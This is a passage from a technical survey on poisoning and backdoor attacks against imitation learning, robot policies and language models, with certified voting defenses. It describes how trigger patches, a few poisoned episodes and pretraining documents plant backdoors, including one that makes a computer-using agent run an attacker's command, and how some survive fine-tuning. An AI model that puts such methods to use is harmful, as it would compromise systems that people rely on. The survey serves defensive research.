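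They then used more than 3,000 taxi trips in an area of Shenzhen with about 500 road segments to learn how strongly drivers avoid each segment. About 10 percent of the training trips were made without a passenger or took obvious detours. The method predicted the routes of held-out trips with passengers better than the two methods it was compared with. Drivers without a passenger have a different goal, finding customers, so their trips are more realistic bad data than random actions. But the drivers were not trying to mislead a learner.

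The method fails against coordinated false demonstrations for two reasons. First, reliability cannot fall below zero, which corresponds to random actions, so the model cannot represent a demonstrator who chooses bad actions on purpose. Second, the learner judges reliability by a reward function that it infers from the same data. In the hard version of the junction in the previous section, the planted right turn is the most common action, so the reward function that best fits all seven drives assigns it the highest reward, and the planted drives look the most reliable.

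"Robust" often has another meaning in IRL. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, start from a range of reward functions consistent with the demonstrations. They choose a policy that does well on average and acceptably under the least favorable of them. This protects against incomplete demonstrations. If the demonstrations are poisoned, the whole range may be wrong, and choosing a policy that balances the rewards within it helps little. Brown and colleagues point out that their method could use the range of rewards inferred by Zheng and colleagues' method, which would combine both kinds of robustness.

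### When the model of the demonstrator is slightly wrong

Even with honest demonstrators, the Boltzmann model is only an approximation. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. They measure the error by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an action's probability under the person's true behavior and its probability under the model, averaged over the person's actions.

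Their negative result applies whenever actions are continuous. For any data set and any limit on the KL divergence, however small, they construct a demonstrator who stays within that limit in every state and whose most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the maximum that the parameter range allows, so the error has no upper limit if the range is unlimited.

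An example from the paper shows how this is possible. A person picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ determines which numbers earn the most reward, and high values of θ favor numbers near 1. The learner sees a single choice, exactly 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. θ is actually close to 0, but the person has a bias that makes numbers in a tiny interval around 1 a billion times more likely than the learner's model predicts. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the person still picks a number from it less than once in a thousand tries. The person's overall behavior therefore matches the model almost exactly, but the one recorded choice falls where the model is wrong.

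Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to be precisely at the recorded actions, which are not typical of what the person does. Their argument is reasonable for honest demonstrators, but less reassuring if someone can choose which actions to submit.

Their positive result assumes that policies are strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downward everywhere by at least some amount c. It rules out an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this does happen, so the assumption can fail without any contrived bias. When it holds for both the person and the model, the expected squared error in the parameters is at most

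(2/c) × the average KL divergence.

Halving the error in the model then halves the bound.

How useful this is depends on c. In the cliff grid, with the reward gap as the only parameter, the curvature at the true gap is roughly the probability of a fall, which is one in nine million, so the factor 2/c is at least 18 million. Planted data also violates the assumption. If 10 percent of trajectories always fall, the probability of a fall levels off at 10 percent as the gap grows, and its logarithm curves in the opposite direction from the one the assumption requires.

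Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence for particular biases, such as caring too little about the future, but these bounds can be very loose. One of their test grids has five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. For a person who discounts by 0.90 instead, the bound on the divergence is 1,200 before multiplying by 2/c, although the squared error in that experiment could never exceed 9.

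The experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. In simulated grids and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, the reward error rose smoothly with the KL divergence. The simulated demonstrators were short-sighted, misjudged the physics, or were still learning the task.

For the test with human data, ten people played Lunar Lander, and Hong and colleagues trained a policy on the pooled recordings by behavioral cloning. This policy stood in for the true human behavior. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the position of the landing pad using a model of the player. This model began as a near-optimal pilot, and the researchers blended in more and more of the human policy. As the model improved, the inferred position became more accurate, with no sign that a small remaining error in the model could cause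 a large error in the position.

This is a fairly easy test, because the learner inferred only one number, every intermediate model lay on a straight path toward the right answer, and none of the players was trying to deceive the learner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They work out exactly which deviations from the assumed behavior keep the reward error below a given threshold, and find that very mild deviations can cause very large errors. This does not contradict the linear bound of Hong and colleagues, which holds only for log-concave policies.

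### Malicious demonstrations that resemble the expert's

Alipanah tested what an attacker can do to maximum entropy IRL with demonstrations that stay close to the expert's. A fraction ε of the demonstrations is malicious, and their average features must lie within a distance κ of the expert's. (The thesis writes δ for the fraction and ϵ for the distance.) The attacker knows the environment and the true reward.

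The formula for the learned policy's reward implies that the attacker does the most damage by making V_A as low as possible. The best attack is therefore the lowest-scoring behavior whose features stay within κ of the expert's, and a standard solver can find it. Alipanah compared this attack with an equal number of random demonstrations that satisfied the same limit. In every run, the learner inferred a reward function from 1,000 demonstrations and trained a new policy on it, and Alipanah scored that policy by the true reward.

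CliffWorld is a short walk beside a cliff, and Four Rooms is a longer search for a goal through narrow passages. Alipanah plots the scores rather than listing them, so the values below are approximate.

| | CliffWorld | Four Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for goal, hazard and each step | +10, −10, −1 | +1, −3, −1 |
| Steps per trajectory | 10 | 50 |
| Score with expert data only | 16 | 0 |
| Largest κ shown for 10% contamination | 10 | 30 |
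| Score with 10% malicious data at that κ | 6 | −8 |

In CliffWorld, 10 percent malicious data did about as much damage as 50 percent random data. If damage is proportional to ε, as the formula implies and the experiments roughly confirm, a malicious demonstration is about five times as harmful as a random one. This does not quite agree with another figure in the thesis, that 10 percent malicious data does up to three times as much damage as the same amount of random data, but malicious data is much more harmful by either figure. As the limit κ was loosened, malicious demonstrations kept getting more harmful, while random ones eventually stopped doing so because random behavior does not head for the worst states.

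Alipanah finds Four Rooms more resistant and attributes this to its milder penalties, larger number of states and longer horizon, which leaves time to recover from mistakes. The formula suggests that the penalties matter most. For a given κ, the loss is at most ε × κ × the length of the true weight vector, so larger rewards and penalties allow more damage. The rewards for the goal and the hazard differ by 20 points in CliffWorld and by only 4 in Four Rooms. With κ = 10 and only malicious data, the score fell to about −80 in CliffWorld and −25 in Four Rooms. The longer horizon protects less than it seems to, because it also allows feature counts to differ by more. With κ = 30, the attack on Four Rooms lowered the score by nearly as many points as the one on CliffWorld.

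The larger values of κ allow attacks that are not very stealthy. If the features count visits to each cell, two ways of spending ten steps can differ by at most about 14, so κ = 10 allows behavior that looks almost nothing like the expert's. With κ = 0.5, the tightest limit plotted for CliffWorld, even a data set of only malicious demonstrations left a score of about 8. By the formula, making 10 percent of the demonstrations malicious would then lower the score by less than 1 point out of 16. An attacker whose demonstrations must closely match the expert's in every feature can do only limited harm to the policy, provided the features include everything that matters.

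In the thesis, Alipanah also studied how to detect malicious trajectories by training a neural network to compress each trajectory into a short list of numbers and plotting the results. The malicious trajectories formed clearly separate clusters in Four Rooms, but in CliffWorld they overlapped with the expert's.

Alipanah proposes robust statistics as a future defense but does not test it. Filtering looks well suited to this attack. When 10 percent of the trajectories are malicious and lie at a distance of 10, they add about 9 to the variance in one direction, which should stand out if the expert is consistent. At a distance of 0.5 they add about 0.02, which a filter would miss, but at that distance the attack does little damage to the policy.

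## Planted triggers, and certificates against poisoning

An attacker who lowers a policy's reward everywhere, as in Alipanah's experiments, risks discovery because the policy also does worse in ordinary tests. A backdoor is harder to notice because the policy behaves normally until a cue, called the trigger, appears. The attacker creates the backdoor by planting demonstrations that link the trigger to some action. Researchers have planted backdoors in a simulated car and in real robot arms, in one case with only three bad demonstrations. The guarantees for robust cloning do not rule out backdoors. Certificates can, because they cover single decisions, but they require much more data.

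### A driving policy with a hidden accelerator

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, used a simulated racing game in which the policy sees images of the road and chooses between accelerating, braking, turning left, turning right and doing nothing. They took demonstrations from an expert, which was a trained program, and added a small patch to some of the images in which it accelerated. They didn't change the recorded actions, so someone checking whether the driving made sense would have found nothing wrong.

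They altered 5 percent of the acceleration images, or 2.31 percent of the whole data set.

| Training data | Mean reward, no patch shown | Accelerates when the patch appears |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 841 | 31% |
| 2.31% altered, red patch | 839 | 96% |
| 2.31% altered, patch of gray noise | 837 | 80% |

The policy trained on clean data also accelerated in 31 percent of the images with a patch, because acceleration makes up nearly half the data. The difference in reward between the first two rows is about as large as the measurement error, so ordinary driving tests would not have revealed the backdoor. Reward began to fall sharply only when more than 70 to 80 percent of the acceleration images contained the patch.

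The trigger's harm depends on when it appears. Kalra and colleagues allowed the attacker to show the red patch at 100 steps of a drive. Showing it at random steps lowered the mean reward only from 833 to 795. When the attacker waited for steps where the policy gave some other action a probability close to 1, the mean reward fell to about −4,700, although results varied widely between drives. Accelerating does little harm on a straight road, but in a sharp bend it can take the car off the road, after which errors compound.

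### Backdoors in real robot arms

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, trained one to make a real robot arm pick up a Lego brick and place it on a black square. They added one or three poisoned episodes to 320 genuine ones. In the poisoned episodes, the instruction contained an unusual word and the arm went to a fixed position instead of doing the task.

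| Bad episodes added | Success without the word | Success with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

Each figure in the last column comes from 90 attempts. Even without poisoning, the trigger word cut the success rate from 50 percent to 27.8 percent, probably because the model had never seen such an instruction, so the backdoor's effect is the further drop from 27.8 percent. With one poisoned episode, the arm still moved roughly as it should but rarely finished the task. With three, it went to the fixed position and stayed there. The trigger word always came first in the poisoned episodes, but it also worked in the middle or at the end of an instruction. The experiment covered one task, one trigger word and one model for each row of the table.

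*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a robot arm's starting posture as the trigger. Technicians routinely set this posture during maintenance, and a slightly unusual one is much less conspicuous than a strange object on the table. Guo and colleagues altered 10 percent of the demonstrations for five tasks, including opening a drawer and inserting a peg, and trained five kinds of model. On a real arm, the models failed in 89.5 to 98.3 percent of attempts that began in the trigger posture. When the arm started in its normal posture, poisoning lowered the success rate by less than four percentage points.

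Some of those failures might have happened without poisoning. Guo and colleagues do not report how often unpoisoned models fail from the trigger posture, and the weakest of them failed to pick up a block about a fifth of the time even from the normal posture. Still, a small change of posture alone is unlikely to make a model fail more than nine times in ten.

Making a robot carry out a different task is harder than making it fail. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to redirect a simulated robot by replacing five of 500 demonstrations. They wanted the robot to put an extra cup on a plate whenever one appeared in the scene, regardless of its instruction, and it did so in 86.4 percent of trials. Without the cup, it completed the instructed task 95.2 percent of the time, compared with 97.6 percent for a clean model.

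This attacker controlled the training as well as the data, and used the model itself to tune the trigger's appearance. Two earlier attacks, which trained in the usual way on a mixture of clean and poisoned data, got the robot to complete the attacker's task in only 7.6 and 14.8 percent of trials, but made it fail at its own task in 93.6 and 87.4 percent. A clean model failed in 5.6 percent of trials when the cup was present. A few bad demonstrations were therefore enough to disrupt the robot, but the attacker needed more control to redirect it reliably.

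Huang and colleagues also tested their attack on a real robot arm, with two poisoned demonstrations for every 200 clean ones. With the trigger present, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed at its own task in 72. Without the trigger, the same policy failed in 32 of 80 trials, so the trigger did not cause all 72 failures.

### Whether clean training removes a backdoor

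People who download a robot model usually fine-tune it (train it further) on their own demonstrations, which could erase a backdoor. When Huang and colleagues trained their simulated robot for 5,000 more steps on clean data, the attacker's success rate fell from 86.4 to 73.4 percent. The robot's success at its own tasks also fell, from 95.2 to 90.2 percent, so the attacker's success may have fallen partly because the robot had become less capable overall.

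*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who publishes a poisoned base model and cannot influence what users do with it. The paper's score is roughly the share of a clean model's successes that are lost when the trigger is present, reduced if the policy also gets worse without the trigger. The figures below were measured after fine-tuning on clean data.

| Method of planting the backdoor | Simulation | Real robot arm |
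|---|---|---|
| BadNet, a classic poisoning method | 7.8% | not reported |
| BadVLA, designed for robot models | 31.7% | 36.6% |
| Method of Zhou and colleagues | 95.3% | 79.8% |

Their backdoor survives fine-tuning because their method confines it to parts of the network that fine-tuning barely changes. An attacker who can only contribute demonstrations cannot choose where in the network a backdoor ends up.

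Guo and colleagues, who planted their trigger through data alone, also tried it as a watermark, a hidden response that reveals whether a model was trained on a particular data set. The response survived light fine-tuning but gradually weakened with more. Backdoors that come only from bad data may therefore fade with enough clean training, but an attacker who controls the training or the released model can make them last. The racing and Lego experiments did not include later clean training.

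### Why average-case guarantees allow a backdoor

The theorems for robust cloning bound the learner's average error on drives that a clean expert would produce. Errors caused by a trigger that almost never appears on those drives add almost nothing to that average.

Suppose a policy copies the expert except that it accelerates whenever it sees a certain sticker. If the sticker appears on one ordinary drive in a million, the policy's trajectory distribution is within 0.000001 of the expert's in total variation, and its regret is at most 0.000001R. Even with unlimited data, the ρ-estimator's regret bound at 1 percent contamination is of order 0.01R for a deterministic expert, so the backdoored policy's regret is well within it. If an attacker puts the sticker along every route, the regret can rise to R. The theorem covers only the conditions under which the expert drove, so it does not rule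 this out.

A regret bound of 0.01R allows total failure in any situation that occurs on 1 percent of drives. This may be acceptable when nobody is trying to cause that situation, but an attacker can cause it on every drive.

Robust estimators may even select the backdoored policy. In the earlier example of the strange road sign, the ρ-estimator rejected the flawed policy because that policy also made errors on genuine drives. Suppose another candidate takes the planted actions after the sign but otherwise behaves exactly like the expert. It ties with the expert's policy on every genuine drive and fits each planted drive better, so even one planted drive is enough for the estimator to select it over the expert's policy.

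The patch in the racing game causes a slightly different problem, because the altered records show the right action. A policy that ignores the patch can fit them about as well as one that relies on it, so the policy the network learns depends on which pattern is easier to learn. A bright patch that always accompanies acceleration is easy to learn. Filters for unusual actions can't detect these records, because the actions are genuine.

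A guarantee against triggers has to apply to individual states, including states that the expert would never reach.

### A vote among separately trained policies

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, developed guarantees of this kind for offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from recorded states, actions and rewards without acting itself. The basic version works as follows:

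1. Assign each trajectory to one of a fixed number of groups, such as 50, using a calculation based only on that trajectory's contents.
2. Train a separate policy on each group.
3. In each state, take the action that most of the policies choose.

The group a trajectory is assigned to must not depend on the other trajectories. If it depended on the order of the files, for example, adding one trajectory at the start could move all the rest into different groups. Training must also be repeatable, so that a group whose data has not changed always produces the same policy.

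Suppose 40 of the 50 policies steer left in some state and 10 steer right. Adding or removing one trajectory affects one group, so at most one policy changes its vote. After 14 such changes, the vote is at worst 26 to 24, and the car still steers left. A fifteenth could produce a tie. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old one leaves its group and the new one may join another, so the result withstands any seven replacements.

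| Vote | Additions or removals withstood | Replacements withstood |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 0 | 24 | 12 |
| 40 to 10 | 14 | 7 |
| 30 to 20 | 4 | 2 |
| 26 to 24 | 0 | 0 |

As with the median-of-means, each bad trajectory can spoil only one group. The certificate holds whatever the bad trajectories contain, and the genuine ones need not be independent or come from a particular distribution.

In practice, the learner has only data that may already be poisoned. The certificate still applies because it covers every data set within 14 changes of the learner's. If the attacker added at most 14 trajectories, the clean data set is one of them, so training on it would have led to the same action.

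The vote can also protect the robot in states that contain a trigger. If the attacker adds 14 trajectories with a trigger, at least 36 of the 50 policies were trained without it. As long as at least 26 of those choose the same action when the trigger appears, the attacker cannot change the result. A robot could check the vote as it acts, and stop or ask for help when the margin is too small.

The certified action is the one that clean data would have produced, and it may still be wrong. In Bühler and Schutera's experiment, the robot trained on clean data did much worse when the unusual word appeared. A vote can stop planted episodes from controlling the robot, but it does not make the robot better at handling strange instructions.

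The guarantee also depends on how many trajectories the attacker alters. In the racing experiment, the attacker altered individual images. If 2.31 percent of the images are altered at random, about 99.9 percent of 300-image drives contain at least one altered image. The certificate then offers no protection because the attack affects nearly every trajectory and every group, even though almost 98 percent of the images are clean.

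### Combining votes over several steps

The vote may be close in the very states where a mistake would seriously hurt performance, such as when a ball is about to reach the player's paddle in a video game. Wu and colleagues call these bottleneck states, and an attacker can target them alone.

When the right action tends to stay the same from one step to the next, adding up votes from several recent steps can increase the margin. In an example from the paper, six policies are tied three to three between two actions at one step, so changing one policy could decide the result. Over the last seven steps, however, the first action has 36 votes and the second has 6. An attacker who takes over one policy can switch all seven of its votes, which reduces the margin of 30 by at most 14. The first action therefore still wins if the attacker takes over any two policies.

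The disadvantage is that the policy reacts more slowly. Suppose a car adds up the votes of 50 policies over the last four steps. All of them vote to continue for three steps, then a pedestrian appears and all of them vote to brake. The total is 150 to 50 for continuing, so the car continues, and that decision would be certified as very robust. The vote is tied at 100 to 100 on the second step with the pedestrian in view, and braking has a clear majority only on the third.

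Another version chooses the number of steps as it goes, up to a maximum, picking the number that gives the largest average margin. This avoids a fixed delay, but an attacker who changes votes can also change the number of steps. In the six-policy example, this version withstands only one change.

### Results in three games

Wu and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and a driving simulator, Highway. In Freeway, the player crosses a busy road, mostly by moving forward. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. In Highway, the player drives among other cars. The table shows results with 50 groups and DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

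| | Freeway | Highway | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes withstood on average, voting on one step | 16.8 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| Changes withstood on average, adding up four steps | 17.2 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| Reward of one policy trained on all the data | 12.0 | 28.9 | 97.6 |
| Reward when voting on one step | 11.0 | 29.1 | 60.3 |
| Reward when adding up four steps | 11.7 | 13.4 | 15.0 |

The policies agree most in Freeway, where the right action rarely changes. Adding up votes over four steps improves the certificates slightly there without noticeably reducing reward, but it is a poor choice in the other two games. On Highway, the policy that used votes from one step changed its action about 56 percent of the time, while the one that added up votes over four steps changed its action only 26 percent of the time and earned less than half the reward.

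Splitting the data had little effect on reward in Freeway and Highway. It may have lowered reward in Breakout, but the single policy's score varied so much between games that 20 runs are not enough to be sure. The averages in the first two rows include many easy states. An attacker needs to change only a few important ones, so an average of 2.1 is only weak evidence that a whole game of Breakout is safe from attack.

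### From single actions to total reward

Wu and colleagues also calculate a minimum for the total reward. Starting from a fixed state, their algorithm finds every action that an attacker could cause with a given number of changes. It follows each action to the next state and repeats the process, building a tree of possible games. The lowest total reward in the tree is the certified minimum.

The minimum is most useful when the list of possible actions is as short as possible. Suppose 22 policies vote left, 20 vote straight and 8 vote right. To make the car turn right, the attacker has to take votes from both left and straight, which requires nine or ten changes, depending on how ties are settled. Switching seven votes from left to right would tie those two at 15, but straight would win with 20. The algorithm takes this into account, and the paper proves that its list is exact when the policies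 vote on one step. When they add up votes over several steps, finding the exact list is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known. The algorithm then uses a longer list that is sure to include every possible action, so the minimum remains valid but may be too low.

The tree can grow very quickly, and the calculations cover only 400 steps of Freeway, 75 of Breakout and 30 of Highway. Over these short runs, the 50 DQN policies scored just 4 points in Freeway and 2 in Breakout without poisoning. The certified reward held up under more poisoning in Freeway than in the other two games.

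These minimums do not cover backdoors, because the tree contains only states that can occur when the game runs normally, and an attacker's trigger creates states outside the tree. The calculation also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which is true of some simulators but not of a real road. The certificates for single actions do not depend on either assumption.

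### How much data a vote requires

Each policy learns from only a small part of the data. If every group contains m trajectories, even a unanimous vote can withstand additions of only about 1/(2m) of the data. The same limit applies to batch size in the median-of-means. For the vote to tolerate 1 percent added trajectories, each policy must therefore learn the task from at most about 50 demonstrations, or 25 if the attacker can replace trajectories.

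The Freeway data had 121,892 trajectories, or about 2,400 per group. In the best states, the certificate covered changes to about 0.02 percent of the trajectories. For Breakout, with 209,049 trajectories, it covered 0.01 percent. The attacks on robot arms used far larger shares. The next table shows the smallest number of groups that could withstand three of these attacks, assuming that the policies all agree without the poisoning.

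| Attack | Changes | Groups needed | Demonstrations per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera: 3 added to 320 | 3 | 7 | 46 |
| Huang and colleagues: 5 of 500 replaced | 10 | 21 | 24 |
| Guo and colleagues: 10 of 100 altered | 20 | 41 | 2 |

In the first case, a model trained on all 320 episodes succeeded only half the time, so policies trained on 46 would probably do much worse. In the second, the demonstrations cover ten tasks, so each group has only two or three demonstrations per task. The row also assumes that the attacker changes only the data, but the actual attack involved control over training.

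Certificates may be more useful for very large collections than the percentages suggest. Bühler and Schutera note that the number of bad examples needed to poison a language model seems to stay nearly constant as models grow. It is unknown whether anything similar holds for larger robot data sets. If it does, a certificate against 17 bad episodes could protect against a real attack even when those episodes are a tiny share of the data. If the attacker instead needs a fixed share, such as 1 percent, the number of bad episodes grows with the collection, and the learner can keep up only by adding groups without making them larger.

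Rare situations are also a problem, as they were for small trusted sets. If most groups contain no example of a situation, most of the policies have to generalize from other situations, and their votes may be too divided to certify anything.

Computing time also rises. Wu and colleagues trained each of the 50 policies for as long as the single policy. With the flexible number of steps, a game of Freeway took 79 seconds instead of 2.5, and a game of Breakout took 108 seconds instead of 2.

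### Using the vote for cloning

The certificates for single actions do not depend on how the policies are trained, so behavioral cloning can replace reinforcement learning without changing the proof. Cloning may be more robust than the certificate guarantees, because the proof counts a policy as corrupted once its group contains one bad trajectory. In reinforcement learning, one trajectory with a huge false reward might be enough to corrupt a policy. Cloning ignores rewards, so the genuine trajectories in a group can outweigh a bad one. The bad trajectory may still determine the policy's action if it contains a trigger that none of the others contain.

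The smaller groups weaken the guarantees on ordinary performance. In the earlier example with 10,000 clean drives, Foster and colleagues' bound on the regret of BC was about 0.015R. Splitting the drives into 50 groups leaves 200 for each policy, which raises the bound for a single policy to about 0.76R. The vote may do better than a single policy, but only if the policies make different mistakes.

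Continuous actions require a different way of combining the policies. Fifty policies will almost never choose exactly the same steering angle, so there may be no majority. One option is the median angle. If an attacker changes up to 14 of the 50 policies, the median stays between the 11th and 40th smallest of the original angles. When those two angles are close together, the attack can change the steering only slightly. But if half the policies pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the median may steer straight into it. For a robot arm with several joints, taking the median for each joint separately can likewise produce a movement that none of the policies chose.

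Vision-language-action models pose a further problem, because engineers normally start from a shared base model. If that model already contains a backdoor of the kind Zhou and colleagues describe, all 50 policies inherit it, however carefully the engineers divide their own demonstrations. When the trigger appears, the policies could vote 50 to 0 for the attacker's action, giving the certificate its largest possible margin. The certificate would correctly guarantee that adding or removing any 24 demonstrations could not change the result, but the attack came through the base model. Protection would require separate base models trained on separate data, or a base model from a source the engineers have good reason to trust.

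## What this means for behavioral data collected from people

Most demonstrations in the experiments so far came from programs or a few people in a laboratory. Larger data sets come from thousands of people the engineers have never met. Robot owners share recordings online, language models learn from what people post on the web, and paid workers or users judge which of two answers is better. Most of these people make only honest mistakes, but a few may be hostile, so one data set can contain both noise and deliberate contamination.

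### Counting people instead of recordings

Suppose 1,000 people contribute driving recordings and 30 of them are malicious. If everyone gives ten recordings, 3 percent of the collection is bad. If those 30 give 200 each and the others still give ten, 6,000 of 15,700 recordings are bad, or 38 percent. An engineer who assumes that at most 3 percent of contributors are malicious must therefore also limit how much each person's recordings count in order to limit the share of bad recordings.

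Having many recordings from each person also makes an attacker easier to spot. Chen, Li and Moitra (2019), in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, study a setting where each user sends k samples and a fraction ε of users may send anything. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017) introduced the problem. When k = 1, an error of order ε is unavoidable, as in ordinary contamination.

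Collecting a larger batch of records from each person limits how much malicious contributors can distort the data. Suppose honest drivers go left at a fork 70 percent of the time, and 3 percent of contributors are malicious. With one record per person, the malicious contributors can all report right turns, which lowers the overall share of left turns by 2.1 percentage points. With 100 records per person, an honest driver's share of left turns has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, so someone who never goes left is easy to spot. Attackers who stay within two standard deviations of 70 percent can lower the overall share by only about 0.3 points.

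That calculation assumes honest drivers all behave alike. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) lets each honest person's distribution differ from the common one by up to ω in total variation. If some honest drivers go left only half the time, attackers can do the same without standing out, and they lower the overall share by 0.6 points. Collecting more records from each person does not reduce that figure.

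The voting scheme of Wu and colleagues should also divide data by contributor. If three malicious people give 200 recordings each and the learner spreads individual recordings over 50 groups, practically every group receives some bad ones. If each person's recordings all go to one group, at most three groups receive bad recordings.

### What a cap can and cannot do

Limiting everyone to ten recordings brings the share of bad recordings in the first example back to 3 percent. But if accounts are free, the cap doesn't limit how much each person contributes, because the attackers can open 600 accounts and give ten recordings from each. That brings the share back up to 38 percent.

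A cap also discards good data, since someone who made 200 good recordings can contribute only ten. It is better to keep all the recordings and limit the total weight of each person's, so that the learner can still use all 200 to judge whether that person is reliable.

Identity checks make each extra account harder to obtain. An attacker who needs 600 accounts would have to recruit 600 people or obtain 600 false identities. The checks don't stop a real person from passing them and then submitting bad data. They may also drive away honest people who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous.

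Provenance records show which account submitted a recording, when, with what equipment, and what anyone changed afterward. They can reveal that 50 apparently unrelated accounts used the same robot. If engineers discover that some of the data from a source is bad, they can use the records to remove everything from that source, although they must then retrain the model. The platform has to create the records itself, because contributors could easily fake any they filled in.

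Bühler and Schutera, who disabled a robot arm with three planted episodes, argue for such records in open-source robotics. The community collection on the LeRobot platform contained 481 data sets with 22,900 episodes, or about 48 per data set. If an attacker must plant 1 percent of the data, as in their experiment, the attack would take about 230 episodes, or five data sets of average size. If three episodes are enough whatever the size of the collection, any contributor could supply them.

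### When a fixed number is enough

Experiments on language models suggest that for some attacks the share of bad data hardly matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models learned from about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio. The other half, all of the two smallest sizes, learned from half or double that amount. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

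The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. At the standard ratio of training text to model size, 250 documents were 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

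The number of poisoned documents can matter even as their share of the data approaches zero, because almost nothing in the clean data contradicts them. In a single pass through the text, each document changes the model once, by an amount that depends little on how many other documents there are. Clean documents would undo the change if they showed the trigger followed by normal text, but the trigger is so rare that the poisoned documents may be the only ones that contain it, even if they are one in a million overall.

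This explanation implies that a fixed number of poisoned documents would stop working for a more common trigger. Suppose a phrase occurs naturally in one document in a million. A collection of 10 million documents contains about ten ordinary uses of it, which 250 poisoned documents easily outnumber. A collection of a billion contains about 1,000, which outnumber the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues suggest another reason for the pattern, which is that larger models learn from fewer examples, and this may offset the extra clean data.

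*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyzes a much simpler case, a classifier with a single artificial neuron. If the neuron's features are fixed in advance, cutting the poisoned share of the data by a factor of 10,000 requires a trigger 100 times stronger. If the neuron can learn a feature that detects the trigger, the trigger only needs to be 10 times stronger. Accuracy on clean inputs gives little warning, because it changes only in proportion to the square of the poisoned share. The model does not exactly reproduce the finding that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough, since the trigger must still get stronger as the poisoned share falls, but it shows how learning features makes small shares more dangerous.

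### Harder behaviors need more

Models can easily learn to produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would persist through the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder behavior in agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command when a certain cue appeared. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the text, roughly 500,000 documents, was enough to install the backdoor in a model with 4 billion parameters. When the cue was an ordinary-looking file path, the agent ran the command in 51 percent of individual tries, and at least once in 32 tries on 93 percent of requests. Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoor.

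With 250 documents, the attack failed completely at every size tested. With 2,500, it worked on at most 1.4 percent of requests, even with 32 tries each. With 50,000 documents and a rare string of characters as the cue, the results show no clear pattern.

| Model size (parameters) | Poisoned share of the text | Requests on which the attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
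| 4 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Each row is a single training run, and three runs of the largest model with 500,000 documents ranged from 3.8 to 20 percent. The results vary too much to show whether the number or the share of documents matters for this behavior, but they do show that 250 documents is not a general threshold.

Adding clean data can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of itself that had instructions to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and a user called Michael had requested each one. A model trained only on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users, the trained model answered in German 72 percent of the time when the user was called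 Michael and never for anyone else.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that contrast explains this. In the poisoned lists alone, the trait could go with either the task or the name. The clean lists have the same task without the trait, so the model links the trait to the name. The effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. The researchers found the same effect when a model learned from outdated bird names and when an image classifier learned from mislabeled digits. A platform that checks each contributor's data by training a model on that data alone could therefore approve a submission that becomes harmful when combined with other contributors' data.

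### Where the share still matters

For attackers who want to make a model worse in general, the relevant measure is the share of the data they poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, replaced a controlled share of a language model's training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The loss in quality grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share. A small, fixed number of bad documents would therefore have less effect as the collection grows.

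Most of the guarantees in earlier sections also concern average performance, so a limit on the share is the right assumption for them. Whether a backdoor works depends on the number of planted examples and how many honest examples contain the same cue. If each account may submit ten documents, an attacker needs only 25 accounts to plant 250. Identity checks that stop anyone from opening 600 accounts might still let someone open 25.

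### Text that strangers add to other people's pages

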